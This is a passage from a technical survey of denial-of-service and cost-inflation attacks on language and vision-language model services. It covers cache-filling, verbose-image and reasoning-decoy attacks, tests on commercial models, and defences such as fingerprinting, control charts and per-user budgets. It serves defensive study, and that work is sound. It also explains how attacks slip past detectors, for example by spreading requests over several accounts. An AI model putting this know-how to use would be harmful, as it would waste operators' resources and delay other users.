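Some requests cost more because of the size of the input, even if the model neither reasons longer nor calls a tool. The two visual token counts that Zhan and colleagues reported for Qwen2-VL fit a simple rule:

visual tokens ≈ (width / 28) × (height / 28) + 9

Each block of 28 by 28 pixels becomes one token, and the other nine are probably markers or prompt text. Doubling both the width and height therefore quadruples the number of visual tokens. The next table counts one token per block and leaves out the nine extra tokens. Its last column uses Zhan and colleagues' finding that an output token takes 11 to 39 times as long as an input token.

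| Input | Visual tokens | Output tokens that take as long |
|---|---|---|
| One image, 224 × 224 | 64 | 2 to 6 |
| One image, 896 × 896 | 1,024 | 26 to 93 |
| Ten images, 896 × 896 | 10,240 | 260 to 930 |
| One 12-megapixel photograph, 4,032 × 3,024 | 15,552 | 400 to 1,400 |
| 60 video frames, 224 × 224 | 3,840 | 100 to 350 |
| 60 video frames, 896 × 896 | 61,440 | 1,600 to 5,600 |

The video rows assume that the model processes each frame as a separate image. Many video models merge neighboring frames or sample fewer of them, which reduces the token count. The time estimates are probably too low for the largest inputs, because attention compares tokens with one another, and the computation this takes grows faster than the number of tokens.

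A model might answer "Cat" for both a very small image and a very large one, but processing the large image could take as much computing time as generating an answer of several hundred tokens. The difference would show up in accelerator time during prefill, but not in a count of visible tokens.

How exposed a service is depends on its model. InternVL3's visual token count did not depend on image size, so a larger picture would not increase computation, but more pictures would. For a model like Qwen2-VL, the operator can calculate the number of visual tokens from the image's dimensions before running the model, so a detector does not have to infer it. Deciding what is excessive is harder, because phones routinely take 12-megapixel photographs and a user who wants to read small print needs the detail.

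Large inputs can also delay other users. Unless the server splits up the prefill, everyone else's next token waits until it finishes. *Chunked prefill* processes part of the input at a time, for example 512 tokens, and generates tokens for other requests in between. A 12-megapixel photograph would take 31 steps of that size. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that this evens out the delay but doesn't reduce memory use, since every processed token still needs space in the cache.

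### The shared cache

Wang, Fan and colleagues tested how much an attacker's long outputs slow down other customers on the same server. Modern servers use *continuous batching*, in which a waiting request can join the batch as soon as any running request finishes, so a long output occupies one place without holding up the others. In a test with batches of 16, where half to three quarters of the requests were attacks, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer because the attacks' larger caches used up memory bandwidth.

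This protection fails when the cache is full. The tested server, vLLM, admits requests in order of arrival. If the next request doesn't fit into memory, shorter ones behind it have to wait, even if they would fit. If running requests outgrow the memory, the server removes one from the batch, discards its cache and recomputes that cache later.

The cache is large but not hard to fill. It needs

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

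for each token, or about 147 kilobytes for Qwen3-8B. After the model's weights, a 48-gigabyte card set to use 90% of its memory has room for roughly 180,000 tokens. About 23 simultaneous outputs of 8,000 tokens would fill it. If a vision model with a cache of the same size ran on that card, a dozen 12-megapixel photographs would fill it too.

The study's attack, Fill and Squeeze, uses long outputs to fill the cache and shorter ones to keep it near the limit. The table compares how long ordinary users wait, on average, for their first token under this attack and under two older kinds. LoopLLM makes a model repeat itself, and ExtendAttack makes it reason for longer.

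| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 1.80 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 3.46 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 1.07 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s |

Fill and Squeeze increased the average wait about 75-fold on Qwen3-8B and 742-fold on Gemma3. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of ordinary requests waited about 400 seconds or more. The answers to these requests could still be their usual length, so counting their tokens would not reveal the delay.

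The results also qualify the paper's claim that attacks on output length are largely ineffective. ExtendAttack multiplied waiting time by about 80 on Gemma3 and by more than 160 on the DeepSeek model, where it did more harm than Fill and Squeeze did using plain-text prompts. Long outputs have little effect on other users while memory is plentiful, but enough of them at once can fill the cache without special timing.

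An operator can detect this kind of pressure from cache occupancy and the length of the waiting queue. The number of evicted requests is less reliable. On Gemma3, LoopLLM caused 3,414 evictions and Fill and Squeeze caused 1,367, but waiting times were 28 times as long with Fill and Squeeze.

High cache occupancy doesn't show which request is responsible, and an ordinary busy hour can cause it. The memory use of a single request can be measured by multiplying the number of tokens it caches by the time they stay in memory. Suppose a server takes 35 milliseconds per output token and generates a 400-token description. With a 265-token image, the request holds an average of 465 tokens for 14 seconds, or about 6,500 token-seconds. With a 15,552-token photograph, it holds about 220,000 token-seconds, 34 times as much, for an answer of the same length.

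Wang, Fan and colleagues argue that a perplexity filter would not flag their plain-text prompts. They suggest tracking each user's ratio of output to input tokens and how often that user's outputs reach the maximum length, but they did not test a detector. The ratio alone would be a poor test, because their prompts produced about 12 output tokens per input token, while an ordinary 20-token question with a 400-token answer has a ratio of 20. Frequent maximum-length outputs would be better evidence, but an attacker could spread requests over several accounts.

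The attack's effect also depends on the server's configuration. The attack did not increase waiting times on Llama-3.1-8B with the context limited to 8,192 tokens, and spreading the model over eight GPUs removed the threat at the tested attack strength. The attack experiments used a single machine with default scheduling and no per-customer cache limit.

Gu and colleagues describe attacks on other shared components. One causes long reasoning in a guardrail model that screens requests, increasing its token count 13- to 63-fold. Another targets systems that answer easy inputs on a small device and send uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. Altered inputs raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9% without adding any requests. Token counts for the main model exclude the guardrail's work, so an operator has to measure the work each component does and how often requests reach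 it.

### Hard problems and attacks

Large amounts of hidden work are often legitimate. Kumar and colleagues found that o1 averaged 20,588 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku and 6,259 on a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. Their decoys raised o1's total to about 7,400 tokens on SQuAD. A threshold low enough to catch those attacks would also flag most Sudokus and probably many Olympiad problems.

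The attacked SQuAD requests are suspicious because they ask easy questions about short passages, which ordinarily take o1 about 160 reasoning tokens. Kumar and colleagues propose deciding how much reasoning to allow from the user's question alone, since an attacker who controls only a webpage can't change the question. An operator could use the same estimate as a baseline for detection. The estimate would be wrong when the difficulty is in the document. "Solve the problem on this page" is a simple question, but the answer may legitimately require thousands of tokens.

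The content of the reasoning provides more evidence. If a user asks about a landing on Mars and the model spends most of its reasoning on an unrelated calculation, something in the retrieved text has probably diverted it. Kumar and colleagues suggest a monitor that checks the reasoning for such diversions but did not test one. Hesitation is weaker evidence. Under attack, a model in the robot study repeatedly corrected itself about a child who was not in the picture, but reasoning models also recheck their steps when they solve difficult problems correctly.

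Comparing requests that share a source could help detect decoys and malicious tools. One answer may take a lot of computation only because the question was hard. If twenty unrelated questions all take a lot of computation whenever the application retrieves the same page, the page is the likely cause. The operator could also compare a tool server with others that do the same job. Repeated calls alone are weak evidence of an attack, since an agent may have to check several times whether a slow job has finished. Writing thousands of tokens for each check would be much harder to justify, although a tool that saves documents does need long inputs.

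None of this helps much when the attacker is the user. The puzzles in *ReasoningBomb* are the request, so an honest user would also expect long reasoning about them. Only a pattern across many requests could reveal that the sender is malicious. A budget for each task would limit computation without requiring a judgment about the sender's intent.

A detector's test results therefore depend heavily on which ordinary requests are included. Almost any count of hidden work looks accurate when those requests are short factual questions and tasks that need one tool. A more informative test would match the attacks with ordinary requests that need about as much computation, such as Sudokus, long documents, high-resolution photographs and agent tasks, and measure how many of those the detector flags.

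## Evidence from deployed services and request traffic

Most tests of attacks and detectors use open models on the researchers' own hardware, with photographs or benchmark questions as ordinary traffic. Much less evidence comes from commercial services, but it gives some idea of how well the attacks work on those services and how varied real requests are.

### Tests on three commercial services

*ChronoPatch* attacked GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with at most 500 queries per service. It sent pairs of ordinary and altered images in random order, with the same prompt and settings, and took the output lengths from the providers' token counts.

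The last two columns of the table estimate the share of attacked outputs that a length threshold with 1% false positives would catch. The "wide" column assumes ordinary output lengths follow an exponential distribution. The "narrow" column assumes a log-normal distribution with the same relative spread as InstructBLIP's caption lengths, whose standard deviation was 31% of the average. Both assume the attack multiplies every output length by the same factor.

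| Service | Increase in output length | Response time, attack / ordinary | Caught, wide spread | Caught, narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 2.25 | 8% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.4% | 1.82 | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.6% | 2.29 | 4% | 10% |

The threshold misses most attacks even when ordinary answers are fairly uniform in length. With the wide spread of lengths, an attacked GPT-5 output would be longer than a randomly chosen ordinary one only 64% of the time.

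The query limit may have kept the increases small. Within 500 queries, the search reached the output cap for 92% of images on the open 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, but only 69% on the 8-billion version and 36% on the 32-billion version. A longer search might have had more effect on the commercial models. All three companies have since released newer models, so the results do not show how vulnerable their current services are.

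An attacker who pays by the token pays for the extra output. The financial risk is greater for a developer whose application forwards other people's images to the service, or for a provider that charges a flat monthly fee.

### Output lengths in production

Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, analyzed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud platform. An exponential distribution closely fitted the output lengths of the text models without a reasoning stage, with one clear exception. A constant probability of stopping at each token produces this distribution, so an output that has reached 500 tokens has as many left, on average, as one that has just started. The 99th percentile of an exponential distribution is 4.6 times the average, so an attack would have to lengthen an average output by that factor to reach it. This is far more than *ChronoPatch* lengthened outputs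 on any of the three commercial services.

Other traffic has a heavier tail. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) reports that outputs in a production trace from an Azure coding service averaged 23 tokens, while the longest had 3,500. If output lengths were exponentially distributed with that average, a 3,500-token output would almost never occur. The same paper describes a set of mathematics, coding and science questions for which the shortest output had 531 tokens, 23 times the Azure average. An output-length threshold that suits one of these workloads would therefore be useless for the other.

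Output lengths also change over the day. For one model, Xiang and colleagues found that the average output was 46% longer in one period than in another period of the same day. This difference is larger than the effect of the attack on Gemini or Claude. Assuming exponential lengths throughout, a threshold set for 1% false positives when outputs were shortest on average would produce about 4.3% when they were longest.

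Typical output length can change even more over longer periods. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a trace of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of one commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Most text outputs had between 10 and 1,000 tokens, and the monthly median fell from a few hundred tokens to below 100. If lengths were exponentially distributed with a starting median of 300 tokens, a threshold set at the 99th percentile would be about 2,000 tokens. Once the median fell to 100, the same threshold would allow outputs up to 20 times as long as the median.

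Reasoning adds to the variation. In the DeepSeek-R1 traffic studied by Xiang and colleagues, hidden reasoning was on average about four times as long as the answer. The distribution of the answer's share of the output had two peaks, because the model tended to give either a fairly complete answer or a concise one. An operator who tracks the ratio of reasoning to answer would need to allow for both peaks.

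### Image requests in production

The Alibaba data also cover 28 million requests with images and 1.2 million with videos, all sent to Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Xiang and colleagues describe the inputs of these requests in detail but not their output lengths. The results for text requests may not apply to them.

Total computation is a poor sign of an attack because ordinary customers can also raise it suddenly. In the input data, the number of image tokens arriving per second jumped nine hours into one day, while the number of text tokens stayed the same. The jump came from a single large customer that had increased its request rate, and an alarm on image load would have flagged this legitimate traffic. The customer's images were all the same size, about 1,200 tokens each, for the whole 24 hours.

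Half of the image requests spent at least three quarters of the time before the first output token on downloading, resizing and encoding images, which happens before the language model starts. *Modality Inflation* used the same trace and found that many requests had only one or two images. Requests with many images were rare but accounted for a disproportionate share of computation and delay.

### Images sent more than once

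A single request gives little evidence of an attack, but an attacker has good reason to send many. A verbose image for BLIP-2 must be used about 220 times to waste as much energy as it took to make, and Gao and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to send many copies of the same image for the attack to be worthwhile. *ChronoPatch* notes that its images can be reused as long as the model and settings stay the same.

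Images optimized for fewer steps need fewer uses before the extra energy the service spends on them matches the energy spent making them. An image optimized for 100 steps took about 6,600 joules to make and led to captions of 70 tokens, compared with 227 tokens at 1,000 steps. Each time it was used, the 100-step image took the service about 119 joules more to process than an ordinary image, so the attacker would need 56 uses to reach that point. An image optimized for 500 steps would need 136 uses.

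The calculation is different when the attacker searches by querying the service, because the service then performs much of the computation needed to make the image. If a search on GPT-5 used all 500 queries on one image and got answers of ordinary length, the finished image would need about 610 uses before its extra output matched the output generated during the search. The search may therefore burden the service more than the finished image does.

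An operator could fingerprint each incoming image, count how often it recurs, and average the output lengths for each fingerprint to make small increases detectable. If output lengths are exponentially distributed and the false positive rate is 1%, detecting the increase with 90% probability would take about 37 uses of an image for GPT-5 and about 130 for Claude.

A consistently long answer doesn't prove that the image was altered, because pictures with many objects also get long descriptions. A crowded street scene that many users ask about would therefore look like an attack. Ordinary applications also resend images, for example when a conversation about one photograph continues over several turns.

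The earlier test that compares answers before and after a small change to the image requires less extra computation when images are repeated. If an image has arrived 200 times, the service already has 200 answers about the original and only needs to repeat some of the questions with a transformed copy. Twenty extra answers would add about 10% to the number generated. If repeated answers vary by 30% and the transformation shortens attacked answers as much as quantization did in the *ChronoPatch* tests, 20 pairs would detect about 94% of such attack images at a 1% false positive rate. This assumes that the transformation doesn't change the length of ordinary answers, which may not hold for pictures with small print.

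### Searches that send similar images

An attacker who uses a service's public interface to search for an adversarial image sends hundreds or thousands of versions of the same picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed using this similarity to detect attacks on image classifiers. Its detector was *stateful*, meaning that it kept a record of earlier queries, and it used a neural network trained to recognize similar images.

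*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the network with a faster method. It applies a one-way hash, which turns data into a short code that is hard to reverse, to many small segments of each image and keeps a few of the codes as a fingerprint. It flags a new image if its fingerprint overlaps enough with an earlier one. All accounts share one fingerprint database, so an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts during a search.

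The system first flagged most of the tested attacks after two to six queries, although the attacks usually needed thousands. One attack that starts from a different picture took just under 40 queries on average to detect. When the service rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded, while 78 to 100% succeeded against the 2019 method.

The same approach looks promising against *ChronoPatch*. Its search starts with 100 versions of one photograph and changes only small patches, so most segments of the image stay identical between queries. On Qwen3-VL, it usually needed hundreds of queries, so a detector that reacted within the first dozen could stop it long before it succeeded. However, Li and colleagues tested only classifiers. Their system also would not help against images computed on another model, because the attacker then sends no search queries to the service.

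False positives are a greater problem in practice. A security camera sends nearly identical frames all day, and a similarity test would flag them. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) address this in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* with a second stage that examines the classifier's class probabilities. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier results, so the probabilities are related over time. The researchers assume that the probabilities for clean camera frames have no such relationship.

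The method detected every attack sequence in some of the tests, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. The best rates for existing detectors were 97% detection and 42% false positives. The improvement is large, but if one sequence in 1,000 contained an attack, more than 98% of alarms would still be false at a 6% false positive rate.

Attacks on output length may leave similar evidence. A search guided by length keeps the images that produce long answers, so the answers should tend to get longer as the search continues. Answers about a series of camera frames should not show this trend unless the scene becomes busier. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested output lengths.

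Attackers can also try to make their queries look less alike. The 2019 paper studied ways to disguise them, and Lee and colleagues modified an existing attack so that it got past Blacklight with little visible distortion. Lee and colleagues' own fingerprints include random choices that the attacker cannot see, which makes evasion harder.

Query speed is much less informative than query content. Nixon and colleagues found that about half of repeat requests from one user to one model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous request, and about 80% came within 10 seconds. Automated programs account for much ordinary traffic, so rapid requests are normal.

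### A control chart for one account

An operator can also compare each account with its own past traffic. The Alibaba data suggests that this would work well for large customers. For one model, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests. The largest customers' request rates varied a lot over 48 hours, but their traffic was stable in other respects, and two of the four that the paper shows in detail had steady output lengths. Monitoring tokens per request should therefore produce fewer false alarms than monitoring total tokens, which also rise whenever a customer sends more requests.

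A *control chart* plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its usual range. Suppose an account sends 200 image requests a day, and its outputs have an average and standard deviation of 400 tokens. If the requests are independent, the daily average has a standard error of

400 / √200 ≈ 28 tokens

A common alarm threshold is three standard errors above the long-term average, which here is 485 tokens. The next table shows how many of the 200 requests would have to be attacks to raise the expected daily average to that threshold.

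| Effect of the attack | Extra tokens per attack | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output 37.6% longer, as on Claude | 150 | 113 |
| Output 81.5% longer, as on GPT-5 | 326 | 52 |
| Output reaches 2,000 tokens | 1,600 | 11 |

The chart is much better at finding a few very long outputs than many slightly longer ones. To detect a small but lasting change, the operator can use an *exponentially weighted moving average*, which combines each day's average x with the previous value of the chart:

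z_today = 0.2 × x_today + 0.8 × z_yesterday

The moving average smooths out random variation, so its three-standard-error limit falls to about 428 tokens. If 20 of the 200 daily requests carried an attack as effective as the one on GPT-5, the daily average would rise by 33 tokens. The simple chart would usually miss this increase. The moving average would be expected to cross its limit on the tenth day, after the attack had added about 65,000 tokens. CUSUM could also detect such a lasting change.

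Both charts assume that the account's ordinary use stays the same, but it often changes. A limit of 485 tokens is only 21% above the average, and small changes in wording can almost double output length, so a customer who edits a prompt could trigger the alarm. Even if its use didn't change, an account with exponentially distributed output lengths would exceed the daily limit on about 0.2% of days, so a service with 100,000 such accounts would get about 200 false alarms a day.

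Accounts with few requests are harder to monitor. At 20 requests a day, the limit rises to about 670 tokens, and a new account has no history. Attackers can exploit this by spreading requests over many accounts. Nixon and colleagues observed many users of one popular model becoming active at about the same time. They suggest that these may be related accounts or coordinated applications, such as ones that split traffic to stay under the platform's limits. To see the whole pattern, an operator would have to group accounts that send the same image or similar requests.

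### A tested per-user defense

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD³F*, tested a defense that gives each user of a text model a reputation score. After each request, the system measures running time, peak memory use, peak processor use, and input and output length. From these it calculates two numbers:

- The *consumption index* compares the request's running time, processor use and output length with the average for ordinary requests.
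- The *tendency index* measures how closely the balance between running time, memory, input length and output length resembles that of ordinary requests.

If both numbers are in their ordinary range, the user's score rises. If only one is, the score falls slightly, and if both exceed their thresholds, it falls in proportion to the consumption index. The server handles requests from users with high scores first. It also gives each user a personal length limit:

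limit = L_min + (S / S_0) × (L_max − L_min)

S is the user's current score, S_0 is the starting score, L_max is the system-wide cap and L_min is twice the average output length. If the average is 200 tokens and the cap is 4,096, a user whose score has fallen by half gets a limit of 2,248 tokens. Once an output passes the limit, the system raises the score of the EOS token so that the output soon ends.

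Output length probably affects the consumption index far more than the other two measurements do. The formula squares and adds the three values, and a length in tokens is usually a much larger number than a time in seconds or a percentage of processor use. Unless the system rescales the values first, a request for a long report would score much like an attack.

The test covered six models and three kinds of attack. Average F1 was 0.97 for AutoDoS and 0.99 for the other two attacks, although two of the AutoDoS scores don't match the precision and recall reported with them. In a simulation with ten users sending five requests each, the system in most scenarios served ordinary users more than four times as fast as a first-come, first-served queue did. Total processing time fell to nearly half.

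These results probably overstate how well the system would work in a real service. The ordinary requests came from the same benchmarks as in the SHIELD test, and such requests rarely need long outputs. The paper states that the defense performs about as well as simple queues when there is no attack, but on the largest Llama model it took 67% longer than the first-come, first-served queue to process the same requests.

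The scoring rule may also have a weakness. An attack with a consumption index of 5 adds five penalty units, but a very short request with an index of 0.2 removes five, provided that both indexes are in their ordinary range. A user who alternated between the two could keep a normal score and a high length limit.

Sivaroopan and colleagues also object that attackers can use several accounts, and that catching an attack from one user does not stop others from sending the same prompt. A shared database of image fingerprints would help with both problems. The reputation system also detects an attack only after the request has finished, so each new account gets at least one long output.

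### Security guidance and other causes of high spending

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes guidance for software developers, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The term covers any application that lets users run excessive computation. OWASP's advice includes per-user quotas, timeouts and continuous monitoring for unusual resource use.

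Besides cost-inflating inputs, the category includes floods of ordinary requests, attempts to copy a model by querying it many times, and "denial of wallet", which means running up the bill of a service that pays by use. Monitoring that follows this advice can detect high consumption without identifying its cause.

One common alternative is theft of a customer's API key, the secret code that identifies an account. The thief can then run their own work at the customer's expense, a practice the security company Sysdig named LLMjacking in 2024. The thief's requests may be entirely ordinary, with nothing in them for an input detector to flag. Programming errors and new product features can also raise spending. The table shows the pattern each cause would likely produce.

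| Cause | Number of requests | Output tokens per request | Repeated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | higher | depends on the thief's task | not expected |
| Program that keeps resending a request | higher | unchanged | yes, if the request has an image |
| New feature that asks for longer reports | may be unchanged | higher | not expected |
| Reused cost-inflating image | may be unchanged | higher for that image | yes |

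A billing total combines request counts with tokens per request and leaves out image fingerprints, so an operator needs separate records of all three.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of the studies discussed here documents a real attacker using a cost-inflating image against a deployed service. Researchers made all the images, including those tested on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Gao and colleagues state that they kept all their experiments in the laboratory.

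This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The trace that Nixon and colleagues published records users, times and token counts but no prompts or images, so nobody could identify an altered photograph in it. Attacks as mild as those on the commercial services would also be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in output length. An operator could look for attacks by keeping image fingerprints for a few weeks and checking the images that recur most often with unusually long outputs.

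## Limiting computation instead of detecting attacks

An operator can also limit how much work any request may cause, without deciding whether it is an attack. Gu and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They observe that most latency attacks make some stage of a system process more items than usual, such as output tokens, reasoning steps or candidate objects in a video frame. A *work budget* limits how many items that stage accepts.

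Attackers can look for inputs that a detector misses, so its error rate may rise over time. A computation limit avoids this problem because it applies to every request. It cuts off ordinary requests that need more computation than it allows, but the operator controls how often this happens by choosing where to set it. A limit also contains attacks that leave no trace in the input. For example, someone who tampers with a model's weights or training data can keep it from generating the end-of-sequence (EOS) token even on ordinary requests, but an external token limit still ends the output.

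Gu and colleagues found little direct evidence that budgets work against published attacks. The clearest evidence comes from software that tracks objects in video. When the software compared no more tracks and detections than the 99th percentile of their ordinary counts, tracking time under attack fell from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues found no comparable test for services that generate text, although two of the attack papers measured their attacks under several output caps.

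### Limits on work and limits on results

A limit saves computation in a stage only if it applies before the expensive step. Gu and colleagues call a limit on what enters a stage an *admission cap* and a limit on what leaves it an *emission cap*. Object detectors illustrate the difference. They propose many overlapping boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates. In one test with four attacks, lowering the maximum number of reported boxes from 300 to 10 reduced the number reported from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. But the software applied this maximum after comparing the boxes, so the result doesn't show that the limit saved any of that computation.

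Both kinds of limit have the same effect on output tokens, because each token takes one decoding step. But an output cap does not limit prefill computation. To limit the work caused by a very large photograph or a long video, the operator has to shrink the image or drop frames before encoding, which can make small print unreadable.

A token limit restricts the computation spent on reasoning only if it counts reasoning tokens. Under the decoy attack described earlier, o1 wrote about 7,400 reasoning tokens before a 40-token answer, so a 100-token limit on the visible answer would not have reduced the computation. A limit on all generated tokens would work, but a model that reaches it while still reasoning returns no answer. The service could end the reasoning earlier to leave room for an answer, but that answer might be worse.

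Other methods shorten reasoning without guaranteeing a maximum length. Gu and colleagues describe a prompt asking for concise reasoning that cut response length by about 48%, and an adjustment to a model's weights that shortened solutions to school math problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. A model may ignore the prompt, and nobody has shown that the adjustment holds under attack. Both could still help by shortening normal responses, which would let the operator set a lower hard cap.

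Agents that call tools need a limit on total output for the whole task. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents under attack averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens per task, although no single response could exceed 16,384. If the operator checked the running total before each call and during each response, and stopped the task at 20,000 tokens, the largest average would fall by 78%. That limit would still be 15 times the highest average without an attack. Agents that routinely make dozens of calls would need a larger budget.

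Limiting each stage separately does not limit the whole system's computation. For example, in a version of the video tracker with an extra step that recognizes objects seen earlier, the limit on comparisons held, but the extra step ran before that limit applied and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking under attack.

### The dispute over output caps

Gao and colleagues call limiting output length an "infeasible" solution to verbose images. Users ask for anything from one sentence to a detailed description, so a service must set its cap high enough for the longest legitimate answers. An attack can then lengthen what should be a short answer up to that cap.

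The table adds energy use to the output lengths given earlier for BLIP-2 on MS-COCO photographs under different caps.

| Cap (tokens) | Ordinary length | Length with verbose images | Ordinary energy | Energy with verbose images | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 J | 90.5 J | 6.8 |
| 256 | 8.2 | 109.1 | 13.0 J | 163.7 J | 12.6 |
| 512 | 8.8 | 226.7 | 16.1 J | 321.6 J | 20.0 |
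| 1,024 | 8.2 | 417.7 | 14.0 J | 586.4 J | 42.0 |

The attack's effect grows with the cap, as Gao and colleagues argue, but the same figures support a low cap for this task. Given the mean and standard deviation of ordinary caption lengths, Cantelli's inequality implies that fewer than one in 1,300 ordinary captions would reach 128 tokens. Lowering the cap from 1,024 to 128 would therefore shorten almost no ordinary captions, and it would cut the energy used on attack images by 85%. Attack images would still use nearly seven times as much energy as ordinary ones.

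LingoLoop uses more of the allowed output length. Fu and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with output caps of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and on MS-COCO every output reached the cap. Average energy use rose from 2,070 joules at the lowest cap to 14,386 at the highest, compared with 475 for ordinary images.

They then raised the cap but kept the images made under the 2,048-token cap. Outputs averaged 7,246 tokens with a cap of about 8,000, 13,163 with 16,000, and 23,845 with 32,000. The last figure is about 350 times the 68-token average for ordinary outputs. If the model used greedy decoding, as in the main experiments, each output would be the same under every cap until it was cut off. In that case, the averages imply that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the outputs had not ended by 16,000 tokens. A cap chosen for the longest report anyone might request is therefore poor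 protection for a service that mostly writes short descriptions.

The objection applies mainly to a single cap for all requests. In the MiniGPT-4 example, a one-sentence description took 10 tokens and a detailed one took 223. A shared cap of 900 tokens would let an attack make the short answer 90 times as long. Separate caps of 40 and 900 tokens would limit the increase to about fourfold in both cases.

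Separate caps are most useful when the attacker controls only the image, because the honest user's prompt then determines the cap. An attacker who also writes the prompt can get the higher cap by asking for a detailed description. But any user can request a long answer without altering an image, so the attacker gains much less over ordinary use.

Reasoning is harder to cap because a question's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that budgets do little harm only where the work has a natural upper limit, such as the number of objects in a road scene. As with a detection threshold, a limit high enough for solving a Sudoku would also let the decoys through.

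### When extra work becomes a service failure

A costlier request doesn't necessarily disrupt a service. Suppose that a request normally takes time T, that one stage accounts for a share f of it, and that an attack multiplies the time of that stage by A. Gu and colleagues show that if the stages run one after another, total time grows by a factor of

1 + f × (A − 1)

and the request misses a deadline D only if

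A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

By the earlier timing formula for the one-billion-parameter InternVL3, a 400-token answer takes about 1.52 seconds, and decoding accounts for 83% of that. An attack would have to lengthen the answer to roughly 1,500 tokens to miss a five-second deadline, which is about 3.8 times the length of a 400-token answer and 150 times the length of a 10-token one. On an otherwise idle device, a cap of 1,024 tokens would limit every answer to about 3.5 seconds, so no attack on output length could cause a missed deadline.

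On a shared server, the result also depends on how busy the server is. In a simple queue model with random arrivals, average response time is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the server is busy. Doubling the number of requests raises response time by a third if the server was busy 20% of the time, but multiplies it by 5.5 if it was busy 45% of the time. Gu and colleagues describe a similar effect in the attack that makes a small model pass more images to a larger one in the cloud. Demand on the cloud model rose 2.16-fold, while the 99th percentile of ordinary users' response times rose 2.3-fold to 12.8-fold, depending on the pattern of arrivals.

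Continuous batching protects other users as long as the server has spare memory and spare places in the batch. Wang, Fan and colleagues calculate that one attack request then delays another user's first token, on average, by at most the attack's prefill time divided by the number of places. With a prefill of 0.26 seconds and 16 places, that is 0.016 seconds, however long the attack's output becomes. The limit no longer applies once the cache is full, and ordinary traffic helps to fill it. In tests based on real traffic patterns, the attacker needed to spend about 40% less at busy times.

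A system loses results when delays trigger timeouts or fill its buffers. In a test cited by Gu and colleagues, a chain of several models with the standard protections either slowed from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second or discarded 96.7% of its data. A timeout also saves no computation if the server keeps generating after the user's program stops waiting.

The harm from a late result depends on what the system does without it. In driving simulations, an attack that slowed object tracking led to crashes in about 95% of cases, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A vehicle that stopped safely whenever results were late might avoid crashing, but an attacker could then keep it from moving.

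### Who bears the cost of a limit

Operators can limit computation per task or account, change the order in which they serve requests, or rely on pricing. The choice affects who bears the consequences of mistakes.

| Measure | What it controls | How an attack can still do harm | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per task | Tokens and tool calls for one task | Many requests, or tasks with a high cap | The user whose answer ends too early |
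| Budget per user | One account's work over time | Several accounts | Heavy users and everyone who shares the account |
| Lower priority | Access to a busy server | Requests that are already running | The user who waits longer |
| Price per token | Who pays for the tokens | Free or flat-fee services | Whoever pays the bill |

An answer cut off by mistake may be missing the last rows of a table or the conclusion of an argument. The user may pay for the incomplete answer and again for a second attempt, which processes the image again. The service can reduce this harm by telling the user that the answer reached a limit and offering to continue it. Each continuation would count toward the user's budget, and a user whose image made the model repeat itself has little reason to request one.

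Limits on the number of requests per account do little against an attacker with several accounts. Wang, Fan and colleagues consider a memory quota for each customer stronger, if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same customer. The 48-gigabyte card described earlier holds about 180,000 cached tokens, so with a quota of 20,000 tokens each, nine customers would have to act together to fill the cache.

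User budgets also give attackers a new way to deny service. If an application sends all its users' requests through one account, an attacker could use up the budget with a few altered images and cut off everyone else.

A shared budget for all users stops attackers from gaining by opening more accounts, but it can also restrict ordinary users. In a test reported by Gu and colleagues, the system already limited each source and gave known customers priority. Adding a global limit on work from unknown users cut the 99th percentile of ordinary response times from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the cloud model then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unknown users, up from 2.8%. The smaller model answered those requests instead, and estimated accuracy across all ordinary users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

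Giving a request lower priority delays its answer but leaves it complete. Wang, Fan and colleagues expect fair queues and priority rules to prevent most of the blocking that occurs when the cache is full. They warn that strict fairness can leave legitimate users with long documents waiting indefinitely. Requests already running also keep their memory, so they continue to slow token generation for other users.

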